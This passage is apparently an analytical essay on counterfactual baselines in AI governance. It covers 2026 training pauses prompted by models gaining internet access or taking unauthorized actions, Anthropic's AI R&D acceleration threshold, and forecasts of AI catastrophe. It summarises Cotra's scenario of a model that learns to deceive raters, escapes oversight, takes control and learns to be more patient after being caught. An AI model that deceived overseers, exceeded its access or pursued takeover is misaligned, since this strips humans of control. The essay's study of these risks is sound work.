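Researchers could in principle test the argument by watching what happens when one leading developer stops. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

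Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused, halting the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that reassigned staff could return to their usual work only after their teams met certain security criteria. Axios observed that both companies were slowing or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

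These pauses are a poor test of the argument. A good test would need one company to stop for a long time while nothing unusual happened to the others. Researchers would then have to estimate how fast the others would have moved, and how strong their safeguards would have been, if the first company had continued. In the summer of 2026, the two companies paused at around the same time, each after problems with its own models. Two weeks is also too short for a rival to redesign its training plans or for many customers to leave. At most, the pauses are evidence against the extreme claim that a company can't interrupt frontier training at all without losing its place, but they don't show what would happen if it stopped for a year.

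Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, a deliberate one, on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said this would give it time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

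Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading companies are close together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both could be right, because Amodei is comparing the delay with the gap between Anthropic and its competitors, while Lifland is estimating how much it changes the date when dangerous AI arrives. A long delay to one training run need not postpone that date by much, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

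Even the six weeks are measured against a baseline, the date when Anthropic would otherwise have begun. A sceptical commenter on the LessWrong post wonders whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. Another replies that faking a pause after a public announcement would be risky, since an employee might expose it. Outsiders would need to see the original schedule to settle the question.

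Dearnaley notes that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by a similar amount in the autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival, which would give it less reason to fear that others will race ahead.

### Sharing out the risk

Even if rivals' behaviour really were fixed, counting only marginal contributions can leave a risk attributed to no one. Suppose either of two developers, working alone, would create a 2-point risk of catastrophe, and the risk is still 2 points when both are working. Each developer's marginal contribution is then zero, as in the earlier cases of preemption, yet together they have created a 2-point risk.

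The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the gap. Each developer's share is the amount of risk it adds when the developers arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order. In this case, the first developer to arrive adds 2 points and the second adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 1 point, and the shares add up to the whole risk.

The table adds two invented cases that are more favourable to a careful company. In one, the company would create less risk than its rival if it worked alone. In the other, its good example also makes the rival safer.

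| | Careful company alone | Rival alone | Both | Careful company's marginal contribution | Careful company's Shapley share | Rival's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One is more careful | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The careful one also improves its rival | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The last row describes the world that defenders of Anthropic have in mind. The careful company lowers the total risk from 2 points to 1.6, so it should not leave while the rival stays. It still has a positive share of the blame, because it would create risk if the rival were absent.

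The marginal figure is the better guide for a company deciding alone whether to quit. Shapley shares are better for dividing a liability bill or deciding how much each developer should pay for safety research. They also have a baseline, since the calculation starts from a world with no developers. For a government, the most useful fact is that stopping both companies would remove the entire risk, which neither number shows.

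### Assessments of the argument

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to like it more after reading it closely. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have spurred governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release would attract less attention. But they never thought a pause was likely, and the exception in the footnote had always allowed Anthropic to avoid one.

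They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and, by its own account, fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could publish more about the dangers and admit that it was unlikely to pause alone. They prefer the third option, and value the Risk Reports especially because these reports cover models that the company uses internally.

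Their approval has limits. Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. It could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. And if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind them all. Amodei's November essay does some of this by proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on using AI to improve AI.

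Other critics doubt that being better than the competition is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be the best available and still "insufficient to meet the moment". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads other companies to race, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. This concession is important because it separates the case for having a careful company from the case for having one in the lead. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the company's risk-taking, signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates.

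Lifland questions whether the argument for staying considers the right alternatives. It compares a world where Anthropic continues with one where it stops alone. He would rather compare the present course with pausing AI research, making a serious attempt at an international agreement, and resuming development, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. In the earlier example, a driver injured by a self-driving car changed the verdict by adding a third option, an alert that would have let him steer to safety. Lifland's proposal could also change the verdict here, if governments would agree to it. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's alternative is available only if Amodei is wrong about feasibility. In that case, a company could be right that stopping alone would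 make the world more dangerous and still be following a worse course than one it could take together with its rivals.

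## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only once its models cross a threshold for automating AI research and development (R&D). Testers can check many capability thresholds by giving a model a task, but this one depends partly on how fast AI is improving compared with how fast it would have improved without AI's help. Nobody can observe how fast it would have improved without that help, so the company has to estimate a baseline from the trend in past progress.

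Anthropic cares about the difference because models that do much of the work of building their successors could shorten each round of development. The other dangers in the company's policy, such as new biological weapons, could then arrive very quickly. Fast progress alone wouldn't prove that this had begun, because companies also speed up research by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

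### Three wordings of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either doubling the rate at which capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. The second is easier to reach, because researchers with twice as many ideas won't make twice the progress if they have no more computers to test them on.

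In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* settled on the rate of progress as the measure and replaced the fixed period with a counterfactual baseline. To meet the threshold, progress now had to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic also added a separate way to meet it, which is to have a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

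The July wording is stricter. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, a company in a normal year uses three times as much computing as the year before and its algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a 9-fold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Progress at one and a half times the normal rate would give 9^1.5 = 27, so a company whose yearly scale-up tripled from 9-fold to 27-fold would be only halfway to the threshold.

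The July change matters most when progress would otherwise have slowed. The table below covers only the speed requirement and uses invented rates, in points per year on some index of capabilities.

| Case | Expected without AI | Fastest earlier rate | Actual rate | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up steady progress | 15 | 15 | 30 | Met | Met |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 7 | 15 | 15 | Met | Not met |
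| People find a better training method | 28 | 15 | 30 | Not met | Not met |

Anthropic's notes on the July version address the second case. The threshold is not met if progress is constant or slowing, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose. But more than half of the progress at the company in the second row comes from AI, and if the cause of the slowdown disappeared (if a chip shortage ended, for example), the company's pace could jump with little warning from the trend.

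Requiring both comparisons works like NTIA's definition of marginal risk for open models, because the baseline that shows the smaller change determines the result. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. His broader complaint is that he expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honoured it anyway, because commitments are meant to hold in such cases.

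### Which years to compare with

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 estimated that effective scale-up averaged about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Doubling that rate would mean two years of growth in one, or a 1,225-fold scale-up. Later versions use a 9-fold rate, though only as an illustration, and doubling it would take an 81-fold scale-up. A year of 100-fold growth would therefore count as a doubling from the 9-fold baseline but fall far short of one from the 35-fold baseline.

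The choice of reference years affects other measures too. METR estimates models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on its updated figures, time horizons doubled every seven months on the original trend but about every three and a half months among more recent models.

| Reference rate | One year at that rate | One year at double the rate |
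|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's illustration | 9× effective scale-up | 81× |
| Anthropic's estimate for 2018–2024 | 35× effective scale-up | 1,225× |
| Original trend in time horizons | 3.3× longer tasks | About 11× |
| Time horizons of recent models | About 11× longer tasks | About 116× |

Time horizons are already growing at twice their original rate. Someone who used the original trend as the baseline would therefore conclude that progress had doubled in speed by 2025, while someone who used the recent models would not conclude this until time horizons doubled every seven or eight weeks.

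Anthropic's policy calls for a baseline of years without significant AI help, but such years are hard to find. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its four measures showed no speed-up, perhaps because it allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. Human researchers developed reasoning models when AI could do little of their work. A baseline that ends before 2024 leaves out that advance, so people using it may wrongly attribute the advance to AI's help.

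A later baseline has the opposite fault, because it can include work already sped up by AI and so make the later acceleration look smaller than it was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code the company's engineers merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of that code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but these figures suggest that AI's help was becoming significant during 2025. The cleanest baseline would run from the first reasoning models to about early 2025, but that is only a few months, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of three model generations.

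### What Anthropic and METR found

Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used its models. METR reviewed that part of the report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing was open to criticism. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

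METR also objected that the argument left out a middle stage, in which AI speeds up research a great deal without fully automating it. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still maintained that the conclusion was right and that the published evidence was inadequate to establish it.

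The August report again rated the risk low. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, found the company noticeably less sure of this rating than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to separate them, so its argument relied more on the capability trend.

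The trend was mixed. Anthropic's in-house capability index, the AECI, put an unreleased system called Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a full range of general skills. If so, a general index could miss the kind of progress the threshold concerns.

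In November, METR published its own assessment, based on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. An earlier estimate was about 1.7 times, and adding more internal models raised it to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

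Because the central estimate is so close to 2, the choice of reference period can determine whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic said in a filing at the start of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic agreed on 10 November, but it was counting models it had not yet built, which the words "observe or expect" allow.

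dprkay (2026), a critic writing on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with several sets of models in *dprkay's Shortform*. In a version that allowed for a jump when Mythos appeared, the line was 1.63 times as steep afterwards as before, which is less than double. dprkay also estimated that the gap of about 1.6 points between some internal and public models equals three weeks of progress at the current trend of 29 points a year. At the slower pace before October 2025, it would equal nearly six weeks.

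nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, questions the cause. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when large-scale training for reasoning arrived. Anthropic's showed no such change then, but sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company had one doubling, so Anthropic's may be the same advance arriving late. On that view, the rate to expect without AI help was already about twice the old one. Progress would then pass the test against the fastest earlier rate but fail the test against the expected rate, as in the third case in the invented table.

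METR's finding that AI caused most of the acceleration is evidence against this, but outsiders can't examine much of the evidence behind that finding because Anthropic redacted it. METR says that many of the redacted items had several plausible interpretations. A reader can reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled and still be unsure how much of the doubling came from AI.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

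A second company's data gave a much larger figure. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

Here N is the number of pieces in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) so that developers could begin to agree on a shared measure of progress.

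*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI measured for models going back to GPT-3.5, all on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 means the model gives the correct next piece of code about 2% more probability on average, and a fall of 0.156 about 17% more.

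Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how loss depends on the computing C used in training:

L = E + A · C^(−α)

No amount of computing can bring the loss below E, and A and α are constants. If a company multiplies its computing by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year.

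In an invented example, the removable part of the loss starts at 0.47 and shrinks by 5% a year. Over four years the loss falls by an average of 0.022 a year, like OpenAI's. For the fifth year, a straight-line trend predicts another fall of 0.022, while the scaling law predicts 0.019. A fall of 0.156 would be about seven times the straight-line prediction and about eight times the scaling-law prediction.

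The two baselines also support different conclusions. The past trend reflects everything that happened at OpenAI, including delays and mistakes, so a company can beat it just by buying many more chips. The scaling law predicts what a given amount of computing should achieve with unchanged methods, so a company that beats it has probably found better methods or data. In the invented example, matching the fall of 0.156 with computing alone would require about ten years' worth of normal growth in computing in a single year. Neither baseline shows whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

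The past trend has a weakness as a baseline here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation should have to beat it.

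If gw is right, the flat years were a backlog, and a fairer baseline would average over the whole period. Carrying the two fitted lines from late 2022 to November 2026 gives a total fall of roughly 0.19, or 0.047 a year. The recent rate is a little over three times this average. But the average includes the disputed acceleration, so it errs in the other direction, and the two figures are best treated as rough bounds.

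A sevenfold change in loss isn't a sevenfold change in AI progress either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz observes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. The loss trend therefore understates progress in those years. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that the test sample was small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how it splits text into pieces.

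Pachocki's proposed use for the measure does not require an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

### Asking developers to work without AI

A randomised trial uses a real comparison group as its baseline instead of a trend. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor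 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to AI's effect, because it was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their own code unusually well. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant. Someone who says that AI has doubled their speed is comparing their actual work with a guess about how it would have gone without AI, and these developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This is a good reason to distrust staff surveys like the one in Anthropic's February report.

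METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and described its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026. Ten developers from the first study returned, and 47 new ones joined. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

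By then, some developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Random assignment still made the comparison fair for the tasks developers submitted, but the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most.

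Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds from the study four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it, and the measured saving is 8%.

METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. Timing tasks had also become harder, because some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on other things while they waited. METR therefore set out to redesign the experiment. Higher pay might bring back some of the missing people and tasks, but even a complete control group may not quite reproduce how developers worked before AI, because those who have reorganised their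 work around it may now work differently without it.

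## Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe

METR could at least ask developers to do some of their tasks without AI. Nobody can run the next century twice, once with AI safety research and once without, so anyone who puts a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe has to assume something about how hard people will try to prevent one. A forecast of 10% could rest on any of these assumptions:

- People respond as the forecaster expects them to. This is an all-things-considered estimate.
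- Nobody does more than now. Concern and spending stay where they are, even as AI improves.
- Nobody works on the problem at all.

The same forecaster could give very different numbers for the three, and it isn't always clear which one a published figure represents.

### What some well-known estimates assume

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or, for example, an inescapable dystopia. *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?* quotes passages in which he starts from the view among experts that AI has about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His estimate therefore implies a risk of about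 1 in 5 if such AI arrives.

Ord's figure is an all-things-considered estimate, and he wrote that it allowed for people taking the risks more seriously as they grew. Business-as-usual figures would have been substantially higher, but he thought they would overstate the danger. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020) reports that he put the total risk from all causes at about 1 in 6, the odds of Russian roulette with one bullet. He described humanity as heading for a game with two bullets but expected people to remove one in time, which implies a total risk of about 1 in 3 under business as usual.

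AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, uses a different baseline. An interviewer asked Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, how likely it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". He first said 80 to 90%, then settled on about 90%.

"Additional" could mean more work than people were already doing, or any further work at all. Later in the interview, Shah explained that he was imagining that the AI safety field vanished but its past work remained, as did conscientious AI researchers whom the field had never influenced. This is close to nobody working on the problem, but not quite the same. The 90% also covers only AI systems that pursue their own goals against people, not misuse.

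These details are easily lost. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* found that the 90% was described in three different ways. The narrowest was the chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without further intervention from "current longtermists" (people who give great weight to the far future, many of whom worked on AI safety early). The broadest was the chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention.

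In a draft published in April 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the question into six premises, gave each a probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Like Ord's, his estimate takes into account how people are likely to respond to the risk, rather than assuming they do nothing, so the rise is hard to interpret. Powerful AI might have seemed closer or harder to control, or he might have lost some faith in how people would respond. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and so became part of the response that forecasters have to predict.

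The blogger Scott Alexander gave estimates on two baselines in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He imagines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He puts the chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity at 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage, and at 20% with the effort companies make now.

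| Forecaster | Outcome | Effort assumed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | What he expects people to do | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | What he expects people to do | 5%, later over 10% |
| Shah, 2019 | Extinction caused by AI working against people | No further work by the AI safety field | About 10% |
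| Alexander, 2026 | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | Current corporate effort | 20% |
| Alexander, 2026 | The same | Only what normal incentives encourage | 50% |

The estimates differ in which outcomes they count, as well as in how much effort they assume. If the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as rule by an abhorrent regime. Counting those cases would raise his estimate from 20% to about 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of AI catastrophe, including mistakes by well-meaning systems and deliberate misuse, and finds it unclear which of them Ord's 1 in 10 includes.

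Ord has revisited his estimate but has not replaced it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that none of his estimates had moved far and that the picture for AI was mixed. Racing between large companies had made things worse, but governments had started to pay attention, and language models had seemed less inclined to pursue goals than the game-playing systems he had worried about. In the November 2025 podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said that reinforcement learning had made newer models more like agents again, and he called the case for AI risk less speculative than when he wrote *The Precipice*. He still thought AI might turn out not to be so hard to align.

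The same ambiguity can go unnoticed in surveys. In one, a self-selected group of about 60 people estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't specify how much effort to assume, so two respondents who agreed about everything could have given different answers.

### Two forecasters who both say 10%

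Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The first assumes that the safety work she expects will happen, and the second assumes that no safety work will be done. Both believe the work would halve the risk.

| | Risk without the work | Risk with the work | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

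The first forecaster thinks AI is twice as dangerous as the second does, and would pay twice as much for the same research, but a donor who heard only the two headline figures would think they agreed.

Neither forecaster has to be certain that the work will happen. If r₀ is the risk without the work, r₁ the risk with it, and q the chance that people do it, the all-things-considered estimate is

risk = q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₀

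The first forecaster has set q to 1. If she came to think the work had only a 50% chance of happening, her estimate would rise from 10% to 15%, although she would have learned nothing new about AI.

One reason to set q below 1 is that several developers plan to turn much of their AI systems' labour towards safety once those systems can do most of the research. Robert Wiblin notes in his introduction to an October 2025 interview with Cotra that no company has committed to a particular share, and that competitive pressure during that period might be hard to resist. A forecaster who lowers q because of this plan is therefore assuming that companies will carry it out.

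Ord and Shah are a real pair of forecasters who appear to agree. Ord says 10% with the response he expects, and Shah said 10% without further help from the safety field. Shah later compared the two himself. He supposed, very roughly, that action by longtermists would halve the risk, which brought his own estimate down to 5%. Ord's figure came to 20% once he assumed that advanced AI would arrive this century. The gap was therefore fourfold, which Shah considered small given how uncertain both numbers were. He then suggested adding about four points to his 5% for the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which would reduce the gap to roughly twofold. (Some of what remains may come from the wider range of outcomes that Ord counts.)

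Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. The choice of baseline adds a factor of two, which matters a great deal to someone deciding what safety work is worth, though not much to someone deciding whether AI deserves any attention, since 5% and 10% are both alarming. Multiplying or dividing every figure in the table by three would still leave the work worth twice as much to the first forecaster as to the second.

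Publishing an all-things-considered estimate can also make it wrong. If donors hear the first forecaster's 10%, decide that the problem is under control and stop funding the work, the risk rises to 20%. The second forecaster's 20% is safer to publish in this respect because it already describes a world in which everyone has relaxed. But readers may mistake it for a prediction, when the second forecaster thinks the true risk is 10%.

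### What "by default" claims

Many arguments for AI risk conclude that catastrophe is likely "by default". Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* uses the phrase to mean without specific countermeasures, assuming that today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI. Karnofsky has compared this to asking where a ship is pointing now instead of where it will end up. Such a conclusion can be a useful warning even if the catastrophe is later avoided.

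Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* gives the fullest version of this argument. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult tasks, with people rating the results.

1. Training makes Alex good at planning and gives it a detailed understanding of its own situation, including how people rate it.
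2. Raters make systematic mistakes, so a pleasing falsehood sometimes earns a higher rating than the truth. Training therefore favours a model that behaves well in most cases and deceives people when it can get away with it.
3. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on scientific research, and people gradually lose track of what the copies are doing.
4. For almost any goal Alex might have acquired, including high ratings, the best strategy is now to take control and keep people from taking it back.

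If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Cotra thinks the likeliest lesson for Alex is to be more patient next time.

She concludes that takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this style of training is enough to produce world-changing AI, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She considers the second assumption plausible, and adopts the other two "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing what might reduce the risk. Her "more likely than not" is therefore a conditional probability. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that all three assumptions hold would get at least a 15% chance of takeover from those cases (half of 30%), and would still have to estimate the risk in the other 70%.

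Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much more confident claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like present techniques and understanding. The title omits the condition about techniques and understanding. A reader could accept the claim and still think extinction unlikely if they expect governments to prevent anyone from building such a system or expect the methods to improve first.

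A commenter on *The Problem*, a LessWrong post, suggests that nobody can model the period between now and superintelligence with much confidence, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, talks about default outcomes instead of giving an overall probability because of a similar intuition. Another participant thinks that details of that period can change the probability of an AI takeover. If people had three years to work with AI of nearly human ability before anything much smarter appeared, he would consider a takeover about a third as likely.

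### Whether ordinary safety work is part of the default

Sceptics usually assume a default that includes some effort by companies to address the problem. In 2019, Shah expected AI researchers to notice failures and correct them without prompting from the safety field. He gave the example of biased AI systems, which had led to a great deal of research on fairness. He expected weak systems to fail in small ways before any strong one failed catastrophically, and he would be surprised if no system attempted deception before one was capable of causing extinction. He thought developers would also have a selfish reason to be careful, because extinction would kill them too.

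Shah now leads work on alignment and safety for advanced AI at Google DeepMind. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. One of his objections concerns the second step of Cotra's argument. Developers might train a model on tasks that last a week, or at most a month. If the model learns to cheat on such tasks, its most natural goal would be a high score at the end of the week, whereas taking over the world would serve only a much longer-term goal. Shah thinks it plausible enough that short-term cheating could develop into long-term goals to justify his job, but he wouldn't predict it.

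Regulation could belong in the default too. Shah has said that many groups argue for caution in important decisions, and that the safety field is only one of them. Alexander expects governments to ban open models after the first serious scare, unless cost has already ruled them out. By 2026, developers also had to comply with Californian and European AI laws. A forecaster who assumes no regulation is no longer describing the default, because someone would have to repeal those laws.

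Cotra replies that ordinary safety work solves a different problem. Her imaginary company also works hard to stop its model from insulting people, encouraging self-harm or deleting a customer's code, because such a model would be hard to sell. Training can fix all of these problems and still leave the model with just as much reason to take control later. Both sides therefore agree that the default includes a good deal of safety work, but they disagree about whether that work would correct a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

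She is also less hopeful than many safety researchers that developers would stop at a dangerous level of ability. If enormously powerful AI can be built, she expects someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race towards it and everyone else to feel some pressure to build it first.

Others reply that self-interest gives developers too little reason to be careful. A company that causes a global catastrophe suffers only a tiny part of the loss, and even a very large country suffers only a minority of it, so each will accept more risk than it would if it counted everyone's deaths. Shah agrees, but points out that the risk can exceed an acceptable level without being high. He thought anything above 1% was unacceptable from an altruistic point of view, so his own estimate of 10% was at least ten times the risk he considered acceptable.

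The training pauses of 2026 fit Shah's expectation that developers react to failures they can see. They don't test his 90% estimate, which was for a world without the AI safety field, because that field helped to produce the safety teams and published policies that OpenAI and Anthropic both had. The pauses also provide little evidence about Cotra's worry, which is about misbehaviour that a model hides. Shah became worried about AI that people could no longer follow or supervise. He doesn't think today's models have reached that stage, so he considers their good behaviour little evidence of how well current methods will work then.

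There is a risk of counting the same response twice. Suppose campaigners warn that AI is dangerous, legislators then pass a safety law, and a sceptic says the campaigners were wrong because the law had always been part of the default. The sceptic may be right that the law makes the world fairly safe. But if legislators acted because of the warnings, the law belongs only in an all-things-considered forecast, not in a forecast of what would have happened without the warnings.

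### Scoring a warning that people heeded

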